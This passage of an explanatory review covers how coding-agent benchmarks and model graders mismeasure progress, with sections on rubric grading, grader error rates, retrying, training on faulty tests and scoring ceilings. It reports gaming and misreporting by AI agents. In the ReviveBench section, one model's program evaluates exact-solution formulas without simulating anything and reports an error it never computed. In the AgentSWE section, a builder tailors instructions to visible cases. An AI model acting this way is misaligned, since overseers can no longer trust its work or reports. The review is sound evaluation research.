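| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 26.5% → 41.2% | 0.225 → 0.155 | 0.904 → 0.952 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 6.9% → 27.5% | 0.157 → 0.148 | 0.867 → 0.944 |

Eight agents form 28 pairs, and the smaller penalty reversed the order of 8 pairs. The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings disagreed on 9 pairs. Applying GSO's scoring rule to the SWE-fficiency results still left 6 pairs in disagreement, so the scoring rule explains only part of the difference. The benchmarks also contain different tasks.

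The harmonic mean suits a user for whom one extremely slow program would be a disaster, and Chen and colleagues don't propose 0.5 as the correct minimum. But the newer model beat the developers' speed on 258 tasks, compared with 212 for the older one, and a reader who sees the official score fall from 0.225 to 0.155 could easily conclude that the newer model was worse at optimising code in general.

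### Rubrics written by a model

Writing a good rubric by hand takes a long time. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., January 2026) used a model to write rubrics for about 25 cents per task.

Their method has two stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the codebase as it was before the fix and writes criteria under four headings:

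- File change: the patch edits the right places and no more than it needs to.
- Spec alignment: the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity: the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things wholesale or make other unwelcome changes.
- Runtime: the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. In the second stage, GPT-5 reads the issue and a patch, and marks each criterion as met or missed. The score is the sum of the weights of the met criteria divided by the sum of all the weights. Neither model sees the hidden tests or the developers' solution, and nobody runs the patch.

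On SWE-bench Verified, patches by Qwen3-32B that passed the hidden tests typically scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing patches often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. A randomly chosen passing patch had an 88.6% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen failing one (an AUC of 0.886, where 0.5 is no better than guessing).

Raghavendra and colleagues then used the rubrics to choose among attempts. Two Qwen models tried each task 16 times, each verifier picked one attempt, and the hidden tests decided whether it was correct:

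| How the attempt was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by a model | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a solution written by a model | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| One overall judgement by a model | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Hidden tests (the best possible choice) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

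The rubrics beat a single overall judgement by 3.5 points for Qwen3-32B and 4.0 points for Qwen3-Coder, but much of that advantage came from knowing the code. The model that wrote the rubrics had read the codebase, unlike the model that gave the overall judgement, so the comparison doesn't prove that many small judgements are better than one. When Sonnet wrote rubrics from the issue alone, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points, which put them slightly below the overall judgement for Qwen3-32B and 2.6 points above it for Qwen3-Coder.

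All these comparisons used a test suite with many known errors as the ground truth. If a rubric preferred a sound patch to a faulty one that passed weak tests, the experiment counted that as a mistake. The results are good evidence that rubrics can predict whether patches pass the tests, but they reveal little about whether rubrics can judge the qualities that tests miss.

Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the reasons these patches lost points as useful, such as missing the root cause, and 46% as unhelpful, such as not using one particular fix. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so human reviewers might have classified the reasons differently.

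### What a score of 0.8 means

A grader that ranks attempts correctly can pick the best of 16, but it may still mismeasure a gain, which depends on the size of the scores. Suppose one grader gives two agents 60% and 70%, and a more lenient grader gives them 80% and 82%. Both graders rank the agents in the same order and could have the same AUC, but the measured gain is 10 points with the first and 2 points with the second.

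Gerek and colleagues at Faros AI tested whether a version of agentic rubrics could serve as a measuring instrument. They scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. When they compared only patches for the same task, the average AUC was 82.6%, so the rubrics usually ranked passing patches above failing ones. They say they haven't validated the size of the scores. They define a score of 0.8 as meeting an estimated 80% of the rubric's requirements, counted by weight. It doesn't mean that the patch has an 80% chance of passing the tests or that 80% of the work is done.

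The developers' own solutions averaged only 0.814, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5. An agent that matched the developers on every task would therefore appear to have almost a fifth of the work left. The cause could be unnecessary criteria, shortcomings in the developers' code or mistakes by the grader, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell these apart. METR faced a similar problem when maintainers accepted only 68% of code that had already been merged into their projects.

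The choice of rubric adds noise to the scores. When the same model repeatedly graded the same patch against one rubric, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.02. When Gerek and colleagues generated a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by an average of 0.11. The number of criteria mattered less in this study. On 44 tasks from one project, rubrics averaging 10, 12 and 23 criteria ranked patches almost equally well. Evaluators comparing two agents should therefore score both against the same rubrics, and generate more than one set of rubrics if the gain is small.

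Showing the grader the reference solution can supply details that the issue leaves out, but it may also lead the grader to mark down a different, equally good approach. Hiding the solution doesn't entirely remove that risk. Gerek and colleagues told the model that wrote the rubrics only the length of the developers' patch, yet correct patches that resembled it still scored higher. The AUC was 87.2% for passing patches written like the developers' and 76.3% for those written differently. The solutions may have been in the model's training data, or its rubrics may have described a conventional approach that the developers also took. Either way, if a newer agent solves problems in less familiar ways, its measured gain could be too small.

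### How accurately models judge code

Calibrating a model grader requires measuring how often it passes bad work and how often it fails good work, ideally for each criterion. Overall agreement with experts is not enough, because a grader that passes everything will agree with them 80% of the time if 80% of the work is correct. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model graders with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 200 agent runs. The graders agreed strongly with the humans on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had kept its working environment intact. They did much worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did through a long log.

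BOBA-Bench shows how badly graders can do on whole pieces of work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used the histories of 140 Python projects to build 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. Ten agents completed an average of 95% of individual requests but only 51% of chains. A major cause was that they submitted faulty work as finished and then built on it. They completed 59% of chains when, after each failed request, they received an outside message saying only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work.

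Cuadron and Gupta then asked whether the models could provide that check themselves. Each of the ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong pieces of work and 1,090 correct ones. The reviewers didn't know who had written the code, and they could write and run their own tests. On average, they were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Four of the ten show how differently they erred:

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Youden's index |
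|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

Opus 4.8 was an extremely lenient grader and GPT-6 Astra was a strict one, but neither could distinguish correct work from incorrect work. Even with Opus 5.5, the best of the ten graders, a real gain of 10 points would be measured as 1.5 points if the grader's error rates stayed constant.

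The error rates also depended on which model had written the code. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own incorrect code but only 37–52% of other models'. They rejected 14–34% of their own correct code, compared with 45–61% of other models'. If two agents each got half their tasks right and the error rates were at the middle of these ranges, the agent running on the grader's own model would score about 76% and the other about 46%. Cuadron and Gupta had already hidden the author's name from the reviewers, so hiding it doesn't prevent this difference.

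These reviews were a hard test because the incorrect work came from agents that had already declared it finished, often after running their own tests, and had probably fixed the most obvious mistakes. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since they came from hidden tests and models wrote the task descriptions.

Mahmud got very different results in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware modules. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the twelve models' rejection rates for correct modules ranged from 2% to 59%. A self-contained module may be easier to check than a change to a whole project. A model's strictness on one kind of code is therefore a poor guide to its strictness on another.

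More computing power doesn't reliably improve model graders. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reasoning models judge code better than other models, but that the effect of extra reasoning effort varies by model family. A grader's verdicts can also change between repeated runs or when the prompt is reworded. Combining graders that run code with graders that only read it worked best.

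### When the agent or the grader changes

A grader's error rates can differ between two agents even when the grader stays the same. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, looked for such differences in patches from 35 agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Three model graders read each issue and patch and judged whether the patch resolved the issue. Li compared each grader's verdicts with the test results for 20 pairs of older and newer agent versions, which gave 60 comparisons.

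In 32 of the 60, the grader's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, the grader's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement but the test results did not. Some of those eight improvements may have been real, since 250 tasks are too few to confirm small ones.

The graders also accepted a larger share of failed patches from stronger agents. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another harness, ranking the configurations by resolve rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by false accept rate (the average rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). This makes the gain from each upgrade look larger than it is.

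Gerek and colleagues found a similar pattern across 15 systems. Passing patches outscored failing ones by an average of 0.480 for the weakest system but only 0.062 for the strongest. Strong agents may write mistakes that look convincing, or their failed patches may be better. The share of failed patches that passed at least some of the target tests rose from 3.8% for the weakest system to 29.8% for the strongest, and some of the other failures may have been correct work that the tests rejected. Both studies treated test results as the truth, so their results can't show how much each explanation contributes. Human reviewers would have to read the patches to find out, and Li hasn't yet had that done.

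When Li calibrated the grader on the older agent's work and used the resulting error rates to correct the newer agent's score, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Labelling the work of both agents avoids this problem, but then the grader saves little effort. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the grader's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

Replacing the grader creates a separate problem, known as drift. Raghavendra and colleagues tried GPT-5-mini and three effort settings of GPT-5 as graders for choosing among attempts, and the results ranged only from 52.6% to 55.0%. The scores themselves are less stable. When Gerek and colleagues raised their grader's reasoning effort from none to medium, the average score changed by more than 0.10 for 107 of 400 patches. If a company upgrades its grader between evaluating two agents, part of the reported gain may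 come from the grader. Regrading the older agent's saved work with the new grader corrects for this.

Some teams check for drift in the grader by regrading a fixed set of labelled work at regular intervals. Li points out that this check can detect a change in the grader but not a new kind of mistake by the agent, because the fixed set contains only old work.

### Trying to break the verifier

Evaluators can find many grading faults before they grade any agent. FrontierCode first checks whether a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution can pass, which exposes false accepts. It then checks whether a valid solution that differs from the reference fails, which exposes false rejects. Finally, it grades four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out between 0 and 100%. Cognition reports an 81% improvement in accuracy over other benchmarks, but its announcement describes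 this figure in one place as a reduction in false accepts and in another as a reduction in all wrong verdicts.

Automated tests need checking too. ReviveBench consists of 10 tasks in which agents restore scientific software that no longer runs and 13 in which they rebuild industrial software from public specifications. Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in its verifiers, of which 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two caused wrong work to be accepted. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model. They may have found more wrongful rejections partly because a strong model's surprising failure is more likely to be investigated than a pass.

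They found some of the false rejects by solving each problem exactly as specified and checking whether the result was accurate enough to pass. The prescribed method could not reach four of the required accuracies. They found other false rejects by looking for models that independently gave the same "wrong" answer. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which had used a scale factor the specification never defined. Such agreement is only a reason to investigate, because models can share a mistake.

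The more serious false accept was in a task to write software that simulates fluid flow. The specification included formulas for the exact solutions, and one model's 134-line program evaluated those formulas instead of simulating anything. It also reported an error of zero that it had never calculated. After Liu and colleagues renamed one item in its output, the program passed every check. The three strongest models had written real simulations, but Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that these models' full marks were evidence of this, because they were not.

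## When the agent is selected or trained with the same verifier

A verifier with a few gaps may do little harm if each agent makes one attempt and never learns the result. The harm grows when developers use the verifier to choose among attempts, train the model or tune the harness, because all three favour whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong work. If the same verifier then measures the gain, it counts that wrong work as improvement. Agents also sometimes pass a verifier without doing the work it is meant to check, and selection and training can both reward this.

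### Retrying until the verifier accepts

Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 10% of incorrect attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones. In 100 attempts, the verifier passes 27 of the 30 correct ones and 7 of the 70 incorrect ones. The measured score is 34%, close to the true 30%.

Now suppose the harness runs the verifier after each attempt, starts again if the attempt fails, and submits the first one that passes:

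| Attempts allowed | Tasks with accepted work (the score) | Tasks with correct accepted work | Share of accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 27% | 79% |
| 2 | 56% | 45% | 79% |
| 4 | 81% | 64% | 79% |
| 8 | 96% | 77% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 79% | 79% |

Retrying doesn't change the last column, because 27 of every 34 accepted attempts are correct regardless of the number of attempts. With unlimited retries, the agent is right 79% of the time, up 49 points from the 30% it would get if it submitted every first attempt. But its score rises by 66 points, from 34% to 100%.

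An imperfect verifier shrinks gains when its error rates stay constant, but it enlarges this one because selection changes the error rates for submitted work. Before selection, the verifier passed 10% of the agent's wrong submissions. With unlimited retries, the harness submits only work that has already passed, so the verifier passes all of the wrong submissions. Youden's index falls to 0, and the score no longer depends on how much of the work is correct. An evaluator who applied the old error rates would calculate a true success rate of (1.00 − 0.10)/0.80, or 112.5%.

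A benchmark that hides its tests prevents the agent from retrying in this way, but pass@k scoring has an effect similar to retrying. In the example, pass@4 is 81%, although the agent produces at least one correct attempt on only 76% of tasks.

### Hard tasks and uneven tests

The 79% figure applies when every task is equally hard. On a task that the agent solves 2% of the time, about 2 correct attempts and 10 wrong ones pass the verifier out of every 100, so only about 16% of the passing attempts are correct. The agent needs nearly nine attempts on average to get a pass, compared with three on the easier task. A pass that took many attempts is therefore weaker evidence that the code is correct.

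*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematics. Human experts re-marked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted and found more wrong answers on problems where the model had needed more attempts. Model graders underestimated how many were wrong.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the result much worse. If the agent solved half the tasks 58% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, its single-attempt score would still be 34%. With unlimited retries, its score would still be 100%, but only 54% of its accepted work would be correct.

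The verifier's mistakes may also be concentrated in a few tasks. If one task in ten had tests that accepted everything and the other tests never accepted wrong work, the average false accept rate would still be 10%. With the original 30% success rate per attempt on every task, about 93% of the work accepted after retries would then be correct. Average error rates therefore aren't enough to predict the effect of retrying.

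### What experiments with retries found

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false accepts limit what retrying can achieve, however much computing power is available. They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check whether those programs were correct. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

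Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by accepting wrong code. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they examined. They point out that this problem would have been invisible if they had used the original tests both to select the programs and to judge them.

Those models are now old, but later work supports the argument. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed published results from 17 models on HumanEval and found that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the original tests. Of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% passed, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o.

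This is compatible with the earlier finding that a larger share of a weak model's accepted programs is wrong. If Vicuna-7B were right 5% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, then at those false accept rates about 22% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. Vicuna would have fewer wrong programs accepted, but it would also have far fewer correct ones.

Selection can also lower performance. When Iyengar used a model grader to filter a single attempt per task on SWE-bench Verified, the resolve rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%. The filter had no other attempts to choose from, so it could only reject work, and it rejected some correct attempts.

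Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight model graders, and a majority vote of nine verdicts made almost no difference. On a set of science questions, where the graders shared fewer mistakes, the same vote raised success by up to 4.8 points.

### Training on the verifier's verdicts

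In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. For coding agents, the reward often comes from tests. A common method called GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that task.

A task from pandas, a Python library for data analysis, shows how a faulty test can affect training. The task was to add a warning when programmers used a feature due for removal, but the issue didn't specify the wording. The hidden test required the original developer's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, while four others failed only because their wording differed. Training therefore rewarded the model for producing that sentence.

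In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, 55% had a test that would reject a correct fix. In a sample of tasks that survived the audit, about a quarter of the patches that passed the tests were wrong.

They then trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks and tested each version on tasks from other projects. The figures are averages over three training runs:

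| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Auditing the tasks added 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. The scores of individual runs overlapped on both benchmarks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

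The training sets ranked differently by reward during training. The model earned the highest reward on the set with the never-solved tasks replaced, but on average this set led to no better results on unseen tasks than the original set. In the original set, 74% of the never-solved tasks had tests that reject correct fixes, but these tests had little effect on training because a model learns almost nothing from a task that every attempt fails. The faulty tests that do influence training are mostly on tasks that the model sometimes solves, and filtering out never-solved tasks leaves them in place.

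A higher reward can also come entirely from weaker tests. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two ways of training a small model on the same 250 MBPP exercises. One used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about 105 additional tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison before collecting the data.

After 400 training steps, the model trained on the original tests had earned 8.37 points more reward than the other model. On unseen exercises it scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. The large advantage in training reward therefore did not appear on unseen exercises.

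About half of the rewarded false accepts in that study were wrong programs. The others included correct programs that the additional tests had rejected. The share of false accepts didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so there was no sign that the model had learned to exploit the weak tests. Larger models, longer tasks or more training might give a different result.

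### Which errors do the most damage

The effect of a verifier's errors depends on how training uses its verdicts. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first used a verifier as a filter, training a model to imitate programs that had passed. Replacing a quarter of the correct examples with wrong ones lowered success on unseen problems by 1.58 points. Hiding three-quarters of the correct programs while keeping the number of training examples the same had no measurable effect, because enough correct programs remained and they were about equally useful.

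The result changed when the verdicts served as rewards in reinforcement learning. A false reject then penalises a correct attempt, so the model learns to avoid something that worked. When the verifier rejected a quarter of correct attempts, the model's attempts during training scored 0.608 on an accurate verifier, compared with 0.696 when the model trained on accurate verdicts. False rejects seemed to hurt performance on unseen problems more than false accepts did, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm.

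Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to write complete games for the Godot game engine. Their filter kept any game that launched without errors. After three rounds of training, the launch rate on types of game not used in training rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. A model grader that played no part in training judged whether the games matched their descriptions. The share that both launched and matched rose from 5.0% to 14.4%. The gain was about 33 percentage points on the measure used in training, compared with about 9 on the stricter one.

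### Three abilities of a verifier

A verifier can be good at choosing among attempts and still be a poor source of rewards. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, compared two reward models, which are models trained to score an agent's work from 0 to 1 without running tests:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from picking the highest-scoring attempt | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
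| Chance that a correct attempt outscores a wrong one | 76% | 67% |
| Average calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Result of reinforcement learning | Steady improvement | Collapse |

A verifier used for training has to separate correct from wrong attempts across the whole set, whereas one used for selection only has to give a correct attempt the highest score. Suppose a verifier gives two correct attempts 0.9 and 0.2, and two wrong attempts 0.8 and 0.7. Selecting the highest score yields a correct attempt. But training that compares each score with the average, 0.65, would encourage both wrong attempts and discourage the second correct one.

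The verifier's scores must also be calibrated, so that about 90% of attempts that score 0.9, for example, are correct. A verifier could rank every correct attempt above every wrong one and still score them all above 0.9, which would make the wrong attempts look almost as good as the correct ones.

Shum and colleagues conclude that separation and calibration both matter for training. Verifier A was better at both, so this comparison can't show which matters more. "Correct" here also means that the attempt passed the benchmark's tests, which contain errors.

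In a later experiment, an agent trained on both test verdicts and scores from a better reward model resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% after training on tests alone. It also did better on four other benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the gain came from quirks of one test set. Evaluators have often judged verifiers by how well the verifiers choose among attempts, as in the main experiment on agentic rubrics, but choosing well doesn't by itself show that a verifier is suitable for training.

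### Tuning a harness against visible tests

Developers can also fit an agent to a verifier without retraining the model, by changing the harness until the score rises. Even if the tests are perfect, the best score will be partly luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a harness on 100 tasks, and every version has a 50% chance of solving each task. The best version will typically score about 59%, but its expected score on new tasks is still 50%.

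In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 25 tasks in which a coding agent, called the builder, has to create, extend or improve another agent. For the ten creation tasks, the builder receives two example cases and a written requirement, such as one for an agent that translates scientific PDFs. It can submit its work repeatedly and receives a score and feedback on the examples each time.

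When the builder finishes, the benchmark freezes its work and runs it on six unseen cases. A model grades the results against a rubric based on the requirement, and a run that crashes or exceeds the time limit scores zero. All the finished agents for these tasks run on the same language model, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect what the builders made.

Five builders each attempted the ten creation tasks, for 50 runs in total. In 11 runs, the builder produced an agent that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

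That drop can reflect more than overfitting, because the unseen cases deliberately cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. A builder that stopped once the examples worked would fail those cases even if it had never adapted its code to the examples. The five optimisation tasks give a fairer comparison, since their visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. On those tasks, the builders raised scores by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. In the most extreme example, a builder wrote special instructions for the categories of task it had seen, and its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases but lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

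Visible cases are still useful during development. Wang and colleagues repeated two creation tasks with different numbers of examples, running the builder three times per condition. Two examples instead of none raised the score on unseen cases by 34.3 points for a PDF translator and 29.3 points for an agent that makes slides. Four examples brought no further improvement.

### A separate verifier for the final score

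The remedy is to measure the final score with a verifier that was not used for selection, training or tuning. In the retry example, suppose a second verifier also has error rates of 10% but makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would pass about 74% of the submitted work, and correcting for its error rates would give the true figure of 79%. If it shared enough of the first verifier's mistakes to pass half of the wrong submissions, it would pass 82% of all submissions, and the same correction would give about 90%. The second verifier's error rates therefore need to be measured on the work that the first one selected.

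To find out whether training made an agent write fewer wrong patches, an evaluator may need different tests as well as different tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, but training on the stronger tests made no detectable difference to scores on unseen tasks. The tests for those tasks also pass some wrong patches, so the scores couldn't show whether the model had started to write fewer of them.

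A model can help write tests, as in SWE-ABS. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes another approach, in which a verifier searches for inputs on which competing programs give different answers.

However, careful checking takes a lot of work. In the SWE-Gym audit, two language models examined every requirement in the fail-to-pass tests. For each suspicious requirement, coding agents wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. Of the 2,265 tasks that entered the audit, only 1,087 remained, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs succeeded. When a single model read the tests without running any code, its verdict matched the audit's final verdict on 91% to 95% of tasks. This simpler check would take much less work, but the researchers didn't test whether it is good enough for training.

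Keeping cases for the final score also leaves fewer for development. AgentSWE holds back 365 of its 515 cases. Even those lose their value if developers keep adjusting the agent in response to the final score, because they are then tuning it to the separate verifier too. To keep using that verifier, developers have to limit how often they look at the results or pay for new tasks and tests.

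## Checking for ceilings and noise

A benchmark may fail to show a real improvement even if its tests are accurate and no developer has tuned an agent against them. Agents may already solve nearly every task, which leaves scores almost no room to rise. The scoring may give no credit for work better than a reference solution. The gap between two agents' scores may be so small that chance could explain it. Tasks may also be so hard that a weak agent and a much better one both score near zero, which is called a floor effect.

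### Too easy or too hard

The newest models score close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, to run Claude Opus 5.5 on 492 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The model passed 422 of the 447 easier tasks and 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest, depending on the run. That is about 93% in total, so even a much better successor could gain at most 7 points, and probably less because OpenAI found faulty tests in the benchmark.

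Longer tasks can reveal differences that a ceiling hides. On BOBA-Bench, agents completed nearly all single requests, but their completion rates for chains of 20 requests ranged from 38% to 67%. Cuadron and Gupta found statistically significant differences in 26 of the 45 pairs of models.

If the tasks are too long, however, every model can score zero. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models working programs with their documentation and asked them to write new code that behaved the same way. None of the models fully reproduced any program, so all nine scored zero under all-or-nothing scoring, even though the best one passed 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

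A more lenient criterion can help distinguish models when scores are near zero. On SlopCodeBench, another benchmark of successive requests, 15 models scored between 2.0% and 14.8% under a strict criterion and between 4.1% and 28.1% under a more lenient one. Using those published scores, Cuadron and Gupta could distinguish 27 of the 105 pairs under the strict criterion and 46 under the lenient one.

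### When better work earns no extra credit

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that when a benchmark stops separating the best agents, the cause is often its scoring rather than tasks that are too easy. Benchmark makers usually release a harder version when this happens.

Their main example is *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 40 past contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. In one contest, people had to write a program that plans a short delivery route, collecting each parcel before dropping it off. Nobody knows the best possible answer to these problems, so contestants can keep improving their programs. The benchmark converts an agent's rank among the human contestants into a performance score, similar to a chess rating, that usually falls between 0 and 3,500.

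Dong and colleagues took published results for 145 models and scored the same runs in several ways. They then sorted the top ten into groups, starting from the best model and opening a new group whenever a model was significantly worse than the current group's leader. The official performance score produced three groups.

A pass/fail score, based on whether a model beat the median human contestant, put all ten models in one group. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, so the score could barely distinguish them. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, some by a wide margin, but the score gave no credit for that margin. Adding partial credit for runs below the median did not change the grouping, but adding credit for the margin above it restored the three groups. The evidence for at least two groups is strong, but with only 40 contests, the third is less certain.

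Raising the bar didn't solve the problem. Dong and colleagues divided the models with known or estimated release dates into 46 from before 2026 and 95 later ones, and looked at the top ten of each:

| Scoring rule | Groups, earlier models | Groups, later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Beat the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
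| Bar chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Partial credit, capped at the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio (explained below) | 2 | 3 | 0% |

A bar set at the contest winner's result separated the best of the later models, but 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones scored zero on every task. A bar that suited the earlier models gave the best later ones the same score. A single bar distinguishes only agents whose ability is close to it, so an evaluator who keeps raising it can't measure progress from older agents to newer ones. In practice, a new version of a benchmark would also contain new tasks, which might help, but Dong and colleagues didn't test that.

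### A score with room above the reference

Dong and colleagues propose a score, the clipped log-ratio, that keeps rising after an agent passes the reference. It needs a quantity to measure, such as how fast a program runs, along with a baseline and a reference result:

score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

Scores range from 0 to 3. Work that fails a validity check, such as a fast program that gives wrong answers, also gets 0.

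Suppose the task is to speed up some code, and the developers made it 4 times as fast. The baseline is 1, meaning no speedup. An agent that doubles the speed scores log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. One that makes the code 8 times as fast scores log 8 / log 4, or 1.5. Here is how that compares with other rules:

| Speedup | Pass/fail at the reference | Partial credit, capped | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
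|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 (reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| 256 | 1 | 1 | 85 | 3 |

A log-ratio score gives every doubling in speed the same credit. Under a linear score, one very large gain can outweigh many ordinary ones. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks accounted for 79% of the linear score, compared with 11% of the log-ratio score.

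The upper limit keeps a task from dominating the total score when the reference barely improves on the baseline. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speedups, one expert solution made its code only 0.1% faster. Without the limit, doubling the speed of that code would score log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693, and this one task would make up a third of the benchmark's total. The limit of 3 is a convention, and it affected only 4% of runs on ALE-Bench.

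### Where graded credit did not help

Allowing scores above the reference matters only when agents often exceed it. On SWE-fficiency, a pass/fail comparison with the experts' speed sorted seven models into four groups, and the clipped log-ratio also produced four. The benchmark's official score, a harmonic mean that a few very poor results can dominate, put all seven in one group. How a benchmark combines its tasks can matter as much as whether it gives graded credit.

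On a set of METR tasks, fewer than 4% of runs beat the human reference, so giving extra credit for beating it would have added little information. On MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions from Kaggle, graded credit was slightly worse than pass/fail. Pass/fail scoring by medals sorted the top ten into four groups, while graded credit sorted them into three because a few extreme results made it noisier.

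Many coding tasks also have nothing to grade beyond pass or fail. Dong and colleagues found 18 tasks among the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 whose tests compare a measured quantity with a threshold. They found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified.

Thirteen of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks were rerun with four models, using tests changed only to print the measured quantity. Three of the models tied on pass/fail. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, every run by those three passed, but Claude Opus 5 achieved a median speedup of 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times each for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But across all 13 tasks, the graded results separated only one more pair of models than pass/fail did, and that result was borderline.

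A high graded score doesn't guarantee acceptable work. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research and development, passes a solution only if it meets a threshold on every metric and workload. Most runs that outscored the human reference overall still missed at least one threshold, while some passing runs scored no higher than the reference. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the pass rate alongside the graded score.

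### Leaders that are too close to rank

The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified lists results that developers choose to submit. Its best entry was still at 79.2% in November 2026, well below what the newest models score elsewhere, so the listed entries still have room to improve. But the top entries have become too close to rank. Dong and colleagues found that the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three groups in September 2024, but spanned 3.6 points and formed a single group two years later.

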